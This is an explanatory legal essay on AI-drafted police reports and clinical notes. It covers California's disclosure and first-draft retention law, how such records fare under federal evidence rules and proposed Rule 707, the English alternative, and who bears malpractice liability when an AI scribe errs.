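*Penal Code section 13663*, as enacted, requires every law enforcement agency in the state to have a policy on reports written wholly or partly with AI. Each report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it. An officer must also sign the report to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.

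An earlier version of the bill required the disclosure on every page, but the final text allows it either on each page or within the body of the report. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still tells staff to put it on each page. This is safer because a single page copied into a court file would otherwise lose the disclosure.

Section 13663 requires the agency to keep the first draft, defined as the initial document or narrative produced by AI alone, for as long as it keeps the official report. For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report. The section does not require the agency to keep the footage. Other rules set how long body-camera video is kept, so the agency could still have a draft after the recording needed to check it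 has been deleted.

The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. Suppose the first draft reads "The suspect swung at me" and the officer changes it to "The suspect raised an arm." Under this provision, a defense lawyer has to attribute the first sentence to the software, rather than present it as the officer's original story and accuse the officer of changing it. The lawyer could still ask why the officer made the change. Nothing in the section makes the draft secret, and the rules of evidence determine whether a jury may see it.

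The section covers software that drafts narratives from camera footage or from an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an officer who pastes typed notes into a general chatbot. The agency must save the first draft but not later ones. If the officer runs the software three times and edits the third version, comparing the first draft with the final report won't separate the software's changes from the officer's. The section sets no penalty for an agency that breaks it.

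Draft One, as EFF had described it, could not comply with the bill. After the governor signed the bill, EFF said police departments could get Axon to change the product, have officers save the drafts themselves, or stop using it. Relying on officers would be the weakest solution, because the drafts are supposed to be a check on the same officers who would be saving them.

Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025 before California's law, requires a disclaimer on reports written with generative AI and makes officers certify that they have checked them for accuracy. According to EFF, only California's law requires keeping the first draft. A Utah defense lawyer can therefore learn that AI helped write a report, but may not be able to find out which sentences it wrote.

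### One disputed sentence under the three rules

A signed medical note reads, "Patient declined chest X-ray." Eight months later, another doctor finds lung cancer. The patient remembers asking whether the X-ray could wait until Friday and says nobody followed it up, but the doctor who signed the note remembers a refusal. Under every rule in the table, the hospital is assumed to keep the signed note and its audit log.

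| Rule | If the patient complains after ten days | If the patient complains after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything at signing | The note, the log and two people's memories | The same, but the memories are weaker |
| Treat the audio as working notes and delete it after 30 days | The hospital can listen to the exact words, though it may refuse the patient a copy | The note, the log and two weaker memories, unless a legal hold saved the audio |
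| Keep the first draft as long as the note, but no audio | Whether the doctor changed the sentence, but not what the patient said | The same, with no loss over time |

Under the working-notes rule, the patient's best option is to complain early and ask the hospital in writing to preserve the audio. Few patients would know to do that, and this patient had no reason to complain until the diagnosis, by which time even Microsoft's 90-day limit would have passed.

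The first draft would help more in some cases than in others. If it read "Patient asked to postpone X-ray until Friday" and the doctor changed this to "declined", the patient would have strong evidence, although the doctor could say that the software had misheard. If the draft did not mention an X-ray, the sentence must have come from the doctor, who may have remembered something the microphone did not pick up. If the draft had the final wording, it would show only that the doctor did not change the sentence. The patient may have refused, or the software may have turned a question into a refusal and the doctor may have missed the error.

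With both the draft and the audio, an investigator could establish what the patient said and whether the software or the doctor made the error. The two don't need the same retention period. The draft is a page of text with much less private conversation than the recording, so a hospital could keep it as long as the note at little extra risk. The audio could have a shorter limit that starts when the patient can read the signed note. Jose Saucedo, for example, learned of his recording only by reading the note in Sharp's patient portal. If the limit starts at the visit instead, and the doctor takes two weeks to sign, a 14-day retention period could expire before the patient can read the note.

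## Using an AI-drafted record as evidence in court

When one side in a lawsuit offers an AI-drafted record, the judge first decides its admissibility, meaning whether the jury may see it. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, then decides its weight, meaning how far to believe it. People who object that "the AI might have got it wrong" often confuse the two. A risk of error is rarely enough to exclude a document, though it can be a very good reason to doubt what it says.

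In a fictional malpractice case in federal court, a 44-year-old man went to a clinic with chest pain. The doctor sent him home, and he died of a heart attack nine days later. The signed note, which an AI scribe drafted, contains the sentence "Patient reports using cocaine about twice a month." The clinic wants the jury to read it because cocaine can cause heart attacks and could be another explanation for his death. The man's widow, who is suing, was in the room and says he was talking about his brother. The vendor has since deleted the audio.

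### One sentence under the federal rules

The clinic has to show that the note is authentic. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the document is what the clinic says it is. A records manager can usually meet this standard with a written certificate under Rule 902(11), without coming to court. The certificate proves that this is the clinic's note of the visit, but not that the patient said anything about cocaine.

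Forgery is a separate problem. In minutes attached to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), a Justice Department lawyer suggested that people claiming disability or veterans' benefits may use AI, or just a word processor, to create fake reports. The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. It has a working draft, Rule 901(c), for items that generative AI has fabricated "in whole or in part". The draft is aimed at fakes that someone passes off as genuine. The widow might call the cocaine sentence a partial fabrication, but her complaint is that the clinic's genuine note is wrong.

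Hearsay is harder because the patient spoke, the software wrote the sentence and the doctor signed it. Under Rule 805, each layer of hearsay needs its own exception.

Federal Rule of Evidence 803(4) admits statements that people make for medical diagnosis or treatment, if they describe things like symptoms or medical history and are reasonably pertinent to the care. The theory is that patients have a strong reason to tell their doctors the truth. Suppose an AI-drafted note records that a man with chest pain told a clinic he had used cocaine, and the clinic offers the note in a lawsuit over his death. His drug use is plainly pertinent to the chest pain. If the note added that he bought the cocaine from a neighbor, the exception probably wouldn't cover that part, since the seller's identity doesn't help a doctor treat him. If the man had survived and sued in his own name, the clinic wouldn't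 need the exception, because a party's own words are not hearsay when the other side offers them.

Rule 801 defines a hearsay statement as something a person asserts, so on a literal reading, the software that drafts a record adds no hearsay of its own. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), which concerned a marker that Google Earth had placed automatically on a satellite image. The court held that such a marker was not hearsay and that concerns about malfunction should be addressed under the rules on authentication.

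An AI scribe's note, however, is closer to an interpreter's translation than to a map marker, because Google Earth computed a location from coordinates, whereas a scribe reports what people said. Several federal appeals courts treat an interpreter as a conduit, so that the translated words count as the speaker's own, after considering factors such as who supplied the interpreter, any motive to mislead and the interpreter's skill. A scribe has no motive to mislead, but its skill is harder to take for granted because it chooses what to keep and rewrites it, while an interpreter is supposed to pass on everything.

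**The signer.** The note is also the doctor's statement that the patient said this. The clinic would rely on the business-records exception, Rule 803(6), which covers a record of "an act, event, condition, opinion, or diagnosis". The clinic has to show that:

- someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time;
- the clinic kept it in the course of its regular activity;
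- making such records was a regular practice.

A records manager can certify all of this too. The doctor heard the patient, so the doctor is someone with knowledge of what the patient said. An AI scribe finishes its draft within minutes, but timing can still be a problem. If the doctor signed two weeks later, the doctor adopted the text after their memory of the visit had faded.

AI drafting matters most under the exception's proviso, which lets the judge exclude the record if the opponent shows that the source of the information, or the "method or circumstances of preparation", indicates a lack of trustworthiness. A 2014 amendment made it explicit that the opponent bears this burden. The widow could point to published error rates, her own memory of the visit and an audit log showing that the doctor signed within seconds. Judges deciding such preliminary questions are generally not bound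 by the evidence rules, except those on privilege, so she could use material that the jury might never see.

The clinic and its vendor hold nearly everything she needs. They know how the software works and what the log contains, and the vendor deleted the recording. A rule that puts the burden on the opponent made sense when doctors wrote notes by hand, because any lawyer could explore how a doctor prepared them in an hour of questions. The rule fits less well when the method belongs to a company that is not a party to the case.

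Even so, most judges would probably admit the sentence. The clinic keeps such notes every day, the doctor was present and signed, and whether the software confused two brothers looks like a question for the jury. The widow could still ask the judge to exclude it under Rule 403, arguing that jurors may simply think worse of a man who used drugs.

### The same sentence in an unsigned summary

Now suppose the doctor never signed the note. The sentence about cocaine remains only in a summary that the software produced automatically, which the clinic finds on the vendor's server after the widow sues.

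| Question | Signed note | Unsigned summary |
|---|---|---|
| Is it authentic? | A records manager's certificate is usually enough | The clinic can show where the file came from, but may also need evidence that the system produces accurate results |
| Does an exception cover the patient's words? | Yes, as a statement for treatment | Yes, if the patient said them |
| Who with knowledge stands behind the text? | The doctor | Nobody, unless speaking near the microphone counts |
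| Was it a regular business record? | Yes | Doubtful, if the clinic's own rules treat it as a draft |
| Whom can the widow's lawyer question about the wording? | The doctor | Nobody |

The clinic's best argument is that Rule 803(6) can cover a record made "from information transmitted by" someone with knowledge, and the doctor and patient both transmitted information by talking. That reading is possible but too broad, because it would turn every automatic summary of a workplace conversation into a business record, including summaries that nobody has opened.

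Rule 1002 also generally requires a party who wants to prove a recording's contents to produce the recording. A doctor's note written from memory is direct evidence of the conversation, but an unsigned summary is based only on the audio, so a clinic that offered the summary alone would arguably be proving the recording's contents without producing it. Rule 1004 makes an exception if the recording was lost or destroyed, unless the party offering the evidence lost or destroyed it in bad faith. The exception would probably cover a routine 30-day deletion, but it might not cover a deletion after the widow's lawyer had written to the clinic.

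A doctor's signature on an AI-drafted note identifies someone who heard the conversation and whom the other side can question, and it completes the record under the clinic's own rules. It does very little to show that what the note says is true. If the doctor signs without reading the note, the clinic still gets nearly all the legal benefit of a signature, but the jury learns almost nothing from it about whether the note is accurate.

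Excluding the summary might not keep it out of the trial altogether. Under Rule 703, an expert can rely on inadmissible hearsay if experts in the field reasonably would, though the rule strictly limits what the expert may tell the jury about it. A cardiologist testifying for the clinic could therefore base an opinion partly on the summary. Such use is more restricted in criminal cases. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that prosecutors may not use an expert to put another analyst's testimonial statements before the jury. Furman reports that most lower courts have read the decision to bar experts from even relying on those statements.

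### Whether the reviewer makes the text their own

The case against AI-drafted minutes starts from the requirement that a record come from "someone with knowledge". Software did not attend the meeting in any sense the law recognizes, and nobody can ask it what it perceived. On this view, its minutes are hearsay without an exception, even if the secretary signs them, because the secretary is vouching for sentences the secretary did not write.

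People have always signed words they did not write. A witness signs a statement that a police officer typed, and a chief executive signs a letter that an assistant drafted. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(5), which deals with records of things a witness once knew but can no longer recall well, covers a record that the witness "made or adopted" while the matter was fresh in their memory. Adoption should arguably also be enough for a doctor or secretary who was in the room, read the AI's draft carefully and corrected it.

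The reply is right in principle, but it depends on conditions that an AI tool makes easier to skip. Rule 803(5) also requires that the record accurately reflect what the witness knew. A doctor who testifies "I read each note the same evening and fix what's wrong" can probably meet that requirement, but one who testifies "I sign about forty of these a day and don't remember this one" may not. The reviewer must also have been present. Where the law lets the chair of the next meeting sign the minutes, a chair who missed the first meeting can't check the draft from memory. A supervisor who signs a trainee's note on a visit the supervisor didn't attend has the same problem.

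Adoption also applies sentence by sentence, even though a signature covers the whole page. A secretary who signs the minutes may remember the vote perfectly but not whether the finance director said "probably" or "possibly".

A shareholder who offers a company's minutes as evidence against the company doesn't need the business-records exception, because under Rule 801(d)(2) a party's own statements, and statements it has adopted, are not hearsay when offered against it. Courts don't require first-hand knowledge for such statements. An AI-drafted sentence that the board approved without noticing is therefore easier to use against the company than for it. Even an unapproved summary could qualify if the secretary emailed it to the directors as "the minutes" and nobody objected.

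An amendment to Rule 801(d)(1)(A) makes signing an AI-drafted record riskier. Lawyers have long been able to use a witness's earlier inconsistent statement to attack the witness's credibility. Under the old rule, the statement could also prove the fact itself only if the witness had made it under oath at an earlier proceeding. The minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) describe the amendment, which drops that condition for witnesses who testify. The Supreme Court approved it and sent it to Congress on April 8, 2026, and it was due to take effect on December 1 unless Congress intervened. Under the amended rule, if the clinic's doctor testifies that the patient denied using drugs, a lawyer could offer the signed note as proof that the doctor heard the opposite. The doctor would have to answer that the software wrote the sentence, and so admit to signing the note without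 reading it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rulemakers have spent more than three years considering a different concern, that a party might present an AI system's conclusions to a jury without calling anyone who can explain them. Rule 702 requires a party calling an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. A police officer who only typed a question into a program is not an expert, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply to the program's answer.

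The published version of Rule 707 required "machine-generated" evidence to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if a party offered it without an expert and it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments." According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the vote to publish on May 2, 2025, was 8 to 1, with the Justice Department dissenting. The Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting committees, approved publication on June 10. The comment period ran from August 15, 2025, to February 16, 2026.

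Of 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) mentions more than 70 comments in the agenda for its May meeting, so some probably came late. Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover an email or a fax. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, preferred "computer-generated conclusions". Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to replace experts with software. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this."

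On May 7, 2026, the committee considered three redrafts. One would have required an expert to prove to the judge that the system was reliable, and another would have required an expert at the trial as well. Members preferred the third, which would ordinarily require an expert to establish reliability but would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. The redraft defines "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires notice to the other side. It also exempts facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

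The committee then decided not to publish the redraft. The Justice Department wanted no rule, arguing that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already require an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Members agreed unanimously to consult technical experts and practicing lawyers on the redraft in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

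LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the purpose of the October symposium was to decide whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are needed at all. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) says the committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. As of early December 2026, Rule 707 had not been adopted in any form.

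### Whether Rule 707 would reach a scribe's note

The rule mostly would not apply to AI-drafted records, because it covers only evidence that a person would have to qualify as an expert to give. Anyone who was in the examination room or heard the recording could testify that the patient mentioned cocaine, without being an expert.

The committee's discussion of Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy data from phones, suggests which machine outputs would have to meet the standards for expert opinion. Owens accepted that a plain copy of a phone may need no expert, but thought those standards should apply if someone then uses an AI tool to identify patterns in the data or work out who knows whom. The outputs of an AI scribe also range from plain copying to this kind of analysis.

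| What the software produced | Who could testify to the same thing | Would draft Rule 707 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of a conversation in English | Anyone who heard it | Probably not |
| Plain summary, such as the cocaine sentence | Anyone who was there | Probably not |
| Summary of a conversation in another language | A qualified interpreter | Possibly |
| Patient's words turned into a clinical term | A clinician | Arguable |
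| Suggested diagnosis | A doctor, as an expert | Yes, if no expert supports it |

Clinical terms in AI-drafted notes can mislead a jury. If a patient says "I wake up gasping" and the note reads "paroxysmal nocturnal dyspnea", the software has interpreted the patient's words in a way a layperson could not. The term points toward heart failure, but someone who wakes up gasping because of sleep apnea or a nightmare could use much the same words. The jury would see the term in the part of the note that reports the patient's own account, where it looks like dictation.

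A suggested diagnosis is a much clearer example. According to Proskauer, one use the committee had in mind was an AI diagnostic report in a malpractice case concluding that a physician had missed something. If the scribe in the widow's case had added "Likely cocaine-induced chest pain" to an unsigned draft, and the clinic offered that line as evidence, the clinic would be offering a medical opinion that no doctor held.

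Even this would be hard to enforce once the doctor signs. Rule 803(6) covers diagnoses, so the clinic can then present the line as the doctor's opinion and argue that Rule 707 does not apply. In its draft note, the committee insists that a party must not evade Rule 702 by offering AI output through a lay witness, but it does not address an expert who signs an opinion without having formed one. The widow's lawyer would have to show that this had happened by questioning the doctor.

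If the rule did apply, vendors' error rates would matter because, under the draft note, a party could rely on objective studies showing "a low rate of error". The clinic would cite the counting method that found the fewest errors. The test by Fox and colleagues showed that the rate depends heavily on the counting rules, so the judge would first have to decide what counts as an error.

### Two views of hearsay and AI

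The committee turned to the expert rules partly because it thought hearsay law would not work. According to Furman's report, the cure for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process, so the hearsay rule probably does not apply.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in an article forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract. Bellin argues that American evidence rules mostly cope with AI, but that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a human acquaintance had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally exclude the testimony. He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit.

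Bellin has the stronger argument about cross-examination. Most hearsay law concerns people whom nobody can cross-examine because they are dead, missing or not in court, and the exceptions identify which of their statements are reliable enough to admit anyway. The committee's own draft note borrows from this law when it suggests that an opponent might attack AI output by showing prior inconsistencies, "akin to Rule 806", the rule for attacking an absent speaker's credibility. This could be quite effective against an AI scribe. If the audio still exists and the tool produces a different note each time, a lawyer could run it five times and show the jury, for example, that the cocaine sentence appears in only two of the notes.

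The abstract's statement that the federal proposal "did not survive its public comment period" is less fair to the committee. The published text did not survive, but the committee kept a revised version under study.

Bellin's approach could matter more than Rule 707 for these records because it would cover ordinary summaries as well as expert conclusions. The software layer in the widow's case adds no hearsay under a literal reading of today's rules, but under Bellin's approach it would need its own exception. Whether the business-records exception could apply would again depend on the phrase "someone with knowledge." If that someone must be a person, an unsigned AI summary might never qualify, however accurate the tool, but if the doctor and patient count as the source, nearly all such summaries might. Courts would also have to decide whether a doctor's signature makes the software's statement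 the doctor's own. If it does, signed notes would be treated about as they are now.

### Decisions so far, and the English alternative

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling on whether a scribe's note or AI-drafted minutes are admissible. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) found few reported decisions on AI evidence of any kind, and uncertainty in the few that exist. The Washington ruling on Gail Raphael's recording concerned a patient's access to it. The closest decisions in Furman's minutes are about videos. A New York appeals court excluded one video as a deepfake, while a federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate another despite a credible challenge.

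The lack of objections in court doesn't show that AI-drafted records cause no trouble, because lawyers may not know that AI was used. In the United States, a medical note doesn't have to be labelled as drafted by software, and a signed note looks the same whether software or a clinician drafted it.

In England, by contrast, the Civil Evidence Act 1995 prevents civil courts from excluding evidence merely because it is hearsay, even if it has passed through several people. A business can prove its records with a certificate from one of its officers. The Act lists factors the judge should consider when weighing the evidence, including whether the original statement was made at the time of the events, whether anyone had a motive to misrepresent matters, and whether the statement was "an edited account". A court would admit the cocaine sentence without much argument about its layers of hearsay.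 The judge would then ask how it was written, because an AI summary is almost by definition an edited account.

English criminal law is stricter. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a representation made "otherwise than by a person" is inadmissible as evidence of a fact if its accuracy depends on information a person supplied, unless someone proves that the information was accurate. The section predates AI scribes, but it fits an unsigned AI summary fairly well. A prosecutor who wanted to use such a summary to prove a patient's drug use would have to prove that the information the patient gave was true, so the summary would add little as evidence.

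The English civil approach suits these records better than the American one, at least where a judge decides the case alone. The quality of an AI-drafted record depends on matters of degree, such as how long the doctor spent on it. A rule that admits or excludes the whole document is poorly suited to judging them. The drawback is that juries, which American civil courts use far more often, may trust a signed medical note too much.

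### How far to believe the record

If the recording survives, it normally settles what people said, and a note that conflicts with it deserves little weight on that point. The recording can't settle what the microphone missed or what nobody said aloud. A note that records a swollen ankle may be right even if nobody mentions one on the recording, because the doctor could have seen it.

Without the audio, the jury in the widow's case has to rely on indirect evidence. If the log shows that the doctor signed eleven notes in four minutes at 9:40 in the evening, the jury has little reason to treat the signature as a second opinion, though this wouldn't prove the cocaine sentence false. If the log shows that the doctor opened the note an hour after the visit and changed "twice a week" to "twice a month" in the cocaine sentence, the sentence becomes far more believable, because the doctor noticed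 it, had a memory to compare it with and left the rest alone. A saved first draft would show the same edit, which is one reason California now requires police to keep their first drafts.

Boilerplate deserves the least weight. If every note from the clinic contains "Discussed risks and benefits, patient verbalized understanding", the phrase is weak evidence that this doctor discussed anything with this patient. A detail like "about twice a month" deserves more weight, because nobody puts that in a template and somebody in the room probably said it. Even so, the patient may not have been talking about himself, and AI drafts are known to confuse relatives with one another.

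The doctor's behavior may be better evidence than the note. A doctor who had just heard that a patient with chest pain used cocaine would normally ask when he last took it, and perhaps order a drug test or warn him to stop. If the chart shows any of these steps, it is consistent with the note's sentence about cocaine. If the doctor did nothing, either the care was poor or the doctor never heard about the cocaine, and neither explanation helps the clinic much.

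Repetition can make a statement look better supported than it is. By the time of the trial, the cocaine sentence might appear in three later notes and a referral letter, and the clinic's lawyer might present these as five consistent records. If the later ones were copied from the first, or the software used the chart to draft them, there is still only one source.

A low error rate may also reassure people more than it should. Suppose ten of 1,000 patients tell the doctor they use cocaine, and a scribe records all ten correctly. It also mistakenly attributes cocaine use to one in 200 of the other 990, or about five people. The scribe is right about cocaine in 99.5% of its notes, yet a third of the notes that mention cocaine use are wrong. If doctors who were present catch and correct four of the five mistakes, 11 notes still mention cocaine use and one of them, or about 9%, is wrong. These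 rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any fact that few patients report, and it gives a rough idea of how much a real review should raise a jury's confidence in a note.

The committee's draft note to Rule 707 lists questions that would help here, even though the rule itself would rarely apply. Courts should look at whether anyone tested the system in similar circumstances, whether anyone independent of the developer evaluated it, what records it keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. For the widow, tests on visits with a relative in the room would be much more useful than an average over all visits. Under the note, judges should also consider telling jurors not to assume evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". A jury that sees only a doctor's signature would first need to be told that a machine was involved.

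Gaps in a record call for particular caution. Rule 803(7) lets a party prove that something did not happen by showing that a regularly kept record doesn't mention it, unless the opponent shows a lack of trustworthiness. Hospitals often argue, for example, that a patient never complained of leg pain because the note doesn't mention it. That argument was reasonable when a doctor decided what to write down, but an AI scribe may have left out a complaint the patient did make. Omissions are the errors a reviewer is least likely to catch, because the draft contains no sentence for the doctor to disagree with before signing.

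## Who pays when an AI-drafted record is wrong

A patient can't win a malpractice case just by proving that a note was wrong. In *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, Unutzer lists the four elements of a claim: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor breached it, the breach caused an injury, and the law compensates that kind of injury. In the United States, the details vary by state law.

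### One wrong drug and four defendants

In an invented case, a family doctor prescribes hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for a woman's itching. The AI scribe writes "hydralazine", a drug that lowers blood pressure, in her note. The doctor orders the prescription separately, so the pharmacy gets the right drug, but the doctor signs the note without noticing the error. A month later the woman goes into hospital with pneumonia, and a hospital doctor copies hydralazine from the note into her medication orders. Her blood pressure falls, and she faints and breaks her hip. Both doctors work for the same hospital group, which bought the scribe and requires its doctors to use it.

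| Defendant | The patient's argument | Likely defense | Evidence that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | Signed a note naming a drug the doctor had not prescribed | Reviewed the note with reasonable care, and the hospital doctor should have checked | The prescription, the audit log, the number of notes signed that day |
| Hospital doctor | Ordered a drug without asking the patient or checking the pharmacy's list | Doctors reasonably rely on a colleague's signed note | The hospital's policy on checking medications, what the screen displayed, whether the patient could answer questions |
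| Hospital group | Employs both doctors, and chose and supervised the software badly | Bought a reputable product and told doctors to review every draft | Purchasing scores, error reports, audits, doctors' schedules |
| Vendor | Sold a product that confuses drug names and gives no warning | The doctor had the last word, and the contract said so | Test results, earlier complaints, a safer design that was practical |

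It is easy to prove that the doctors owed a duty of care. Courts have held that physicians must keep competent records, according to Unutzer, and the hospital doctor owes the same care as in any other treatment.

Breach is harder to prove because the law does not require perfection. A signature makes the family doctor responsible for the note, but a jury would still have to find that a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the mistake. This doctor had chosen the drug minutes earlier and could have compared the note with the prescription. The doctor would have a stronger defense if another doctor had prescribed the drug and the patient had mumbled its name.

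The family doctor would then blame the hospital doctor for the injury. That argument usually fails when the later mistake was foreseeable, and doctors write notes partly so that colleagues can rely on them. For this reason, Unutzer thinks the risk is higher where patients see many clinicians. The hospital doctor's carelessness would more likely reduce the family doctor's share of the damages than eliminate it. If a nurse had questioned the order and withheld the drug, the patient would have no injury to sue over, even though both doctors had made the same mistakes.

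The doctor who is blamed may not have to pay, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. The hospital group or its insurer would probably pay for both doctors. An insurer that settles a claim against a named doctor must still report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals check before giving a doctor privileges. In England, state schemes cover negligence claims against NHS hospitals and general practitioners. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme pays for treatment injuries without proof of fault, and patients there generally can't sue for compensation.

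### An insulin dose typed as 80 units

The closest precedent involves human typists. In 2008 Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes, left Thomas Hospital in Alabama after treatment for dialysis problems. Her doctor dictated the discharge summary, and the hospital sent the dictation to an American company for transcription. Birmingham Medical News' *Legal Perils of Problematic Transcription* reports that typists in India transcribed it and made three critical errors, one of which changed 8 units of insulin to 80. According to Relias Media's *Legal Review & Commentary*, a rehabilitation facility relied on the hospital's paperwork and gave her the 80 units, and she never regained consciousness.

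In December 2012 the hospital and three other firms faced a $140 million judgment, according to Associated Press' *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012). Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards* notes that the jury awarded double what the family's lawyer had recommended. *Transcription outsourcing leads to woman’s death, $140M settlement*, a law firm's summary of local television coverage, reports no finding of fault against the patient's doctor or the second facility. The judgment included the hospital even though it said it had not known that its contractor used subcontractors.

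The amount is a poor guide to what another patient might win, because Alabama allows only punitive damages for wrongful death. The verdict also doesn't bind other courts. But the jury held the hospital and companies involved in producing the text liable, which is evidence against the common view that the clinician always pays for a wrong record.

A patient might find it harder to sue an AI vendor than a transcription company. A lawyer can prove that a typist was careless by showing what a competent typist would have heard. Software can't be careless, so the patient would have to prove that the company designed it badly, tested it too little or failed to warn customers.

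### Whether the signer now carries more of the risk

Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, reports that the signing physician, not the vendor, is liable in nearly every scenario. The signer is the easiest defendant to identify, owed the patient a duty of care, and usually has malpractice insurance.

Legal commentators also apply the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which makes the physician in charge responsible for errors they could have caught. Courts developed the doctrine for surgeons directing an operating room, and many states have since abandoned it. It fits software awkwardly because a doctor can't direct how a vendor builds its model the way a surgeon can tell a nurse to recount the sponges.

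AI scribes mostly haven't changed clinicians' legal liability for their notes, although critics say they have shifted liability to clinicians, who remain responsible for wording they no longer control. Medicare already held doctors responsible for notes that human scribes wrote. MICA's *AI Scribes Pose Liability Risks*, guidance from a malpractice insurer, points out that dictation and speech recognition caused errors long before AI scribes, and that clinicians were always responsible for catching them.

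The claim is more accurate as a description of the work, because spotting a wrong drug in a draft can be harder than writing the right one. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told *Medical Economics* that nobody would be fully attentive to the fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones. Doctors still control the final text because they can change any sentence, but that control is of little use if they have no time to check the draft or if the vendor has deleted the audio.

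In negligence cases, courts can allow for this by asking what a careful reviewer would have caught. But juries may treat every missed error as proof of a careless review. MICA describes a duty to "catch and correct errors", which, read literally, would make doctors guarantee software they did not build. The standard could also become too lax. Courts often judge doctors by what their profession accepts, so if nearly all doctors skimmed AI drafts, skimming might become acceptable. Written guidance makes that less likely. *Using AI medical scribes*, published in July 2025 by TMLT, another malpractice insurer, cites the Federation of State Medical Boards' position that physicians remain fully responsible for their documentation, however they produced it.

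In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If an organization requires doctors to use a particular product, the association wants that organization or the vendor held responsible for harmful errors.

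The association represents the doctors such a law would protect, and the phrase "as intended" could make that protection narrower than it sounds. If the vendor's instructions tell doctors to review each draft, a doctor who signed without reading did not use the scribe as intended. The law would then mainly protect doctors who reviewed carefully but missed something. A jury might excuse them anyway, though the law would spare them a trial. For patients, the insurance requirement matters more, because shielding the doctor leaves them worse off if the vendor can't pay.

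### The case against the hospital

Hospitals, rather than individual doctors, choose the AI scribe, decide which warnings to switch on, and set how many patients a doctor sees before reviewing the drafts. A patient's lawyer would ask for the records of those decisions. A purchasing file like Ontario's, where accuracy counted for about 4% of the score, would be damaging evidence, as would a year of error reports that nobody acted on. According to Shryock, UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it.

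Hospitals have faced similar claims over other software. Kusterbeck describes a study of 51 malpractice cases over injuries that patients blamed on AI or other software. Most concerned defective or malfunctioning programs, including some that hospitals had failed to update. Stanford HAI's *Liability Risk Healthcare AI* (2024) describes a case in which patients alleged that an Atlanta hospital had harmed them by not updating a surgical microscope's software. Because the software performed administrative functions, the patients could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice.

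That distinction could matter for AI scribes, because many states place extra restrictions on malpractice claims, such as requiring early expert reports or limiting damages. The Vancouver Clinic kept a recording from Gail Raphael by arguing that its scribe served an administrative purpose. An injured patient could use the same description to argue that a claim is for ordinary negligence. A court might respond that "administrative" means something different in a medical-records law, but hospitals should expect the argument.

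### The case against the vendor

The most useful decision for patients is the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022). A surgeon at a Virginia hospital ordered continuous oxygen monitoring for Michael Taylor, aged 25, after an operation. The order screen in Cerner's software showed that monitoring would start immediately. A later screen gave the real start time, 10 a.m. the next day, but listed 30 orders and displayed the details of only the first few. The surgeon approved them as a group. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen continuously overnight, and he suffered brain damage.

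Taylor's grandmother settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, then sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for the company, but the appeals court voted two to one to send the case back for trial. It held that a jury could find two design defects: the misleading start time and a system that let doctors approve orders without seeing their details. It also held that an injury can have several causes under Virginia law, so the grandmother did not have to rule out the others.

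An AI scribe that lets a doctor sign a draft without opening it has much the same feature. The vendor would argue that the signature makes the doctor responsible for the error, but in *Lowe* the surgeon had also approved the mistake, and Cerner still faced a trial. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, even in that circuit.

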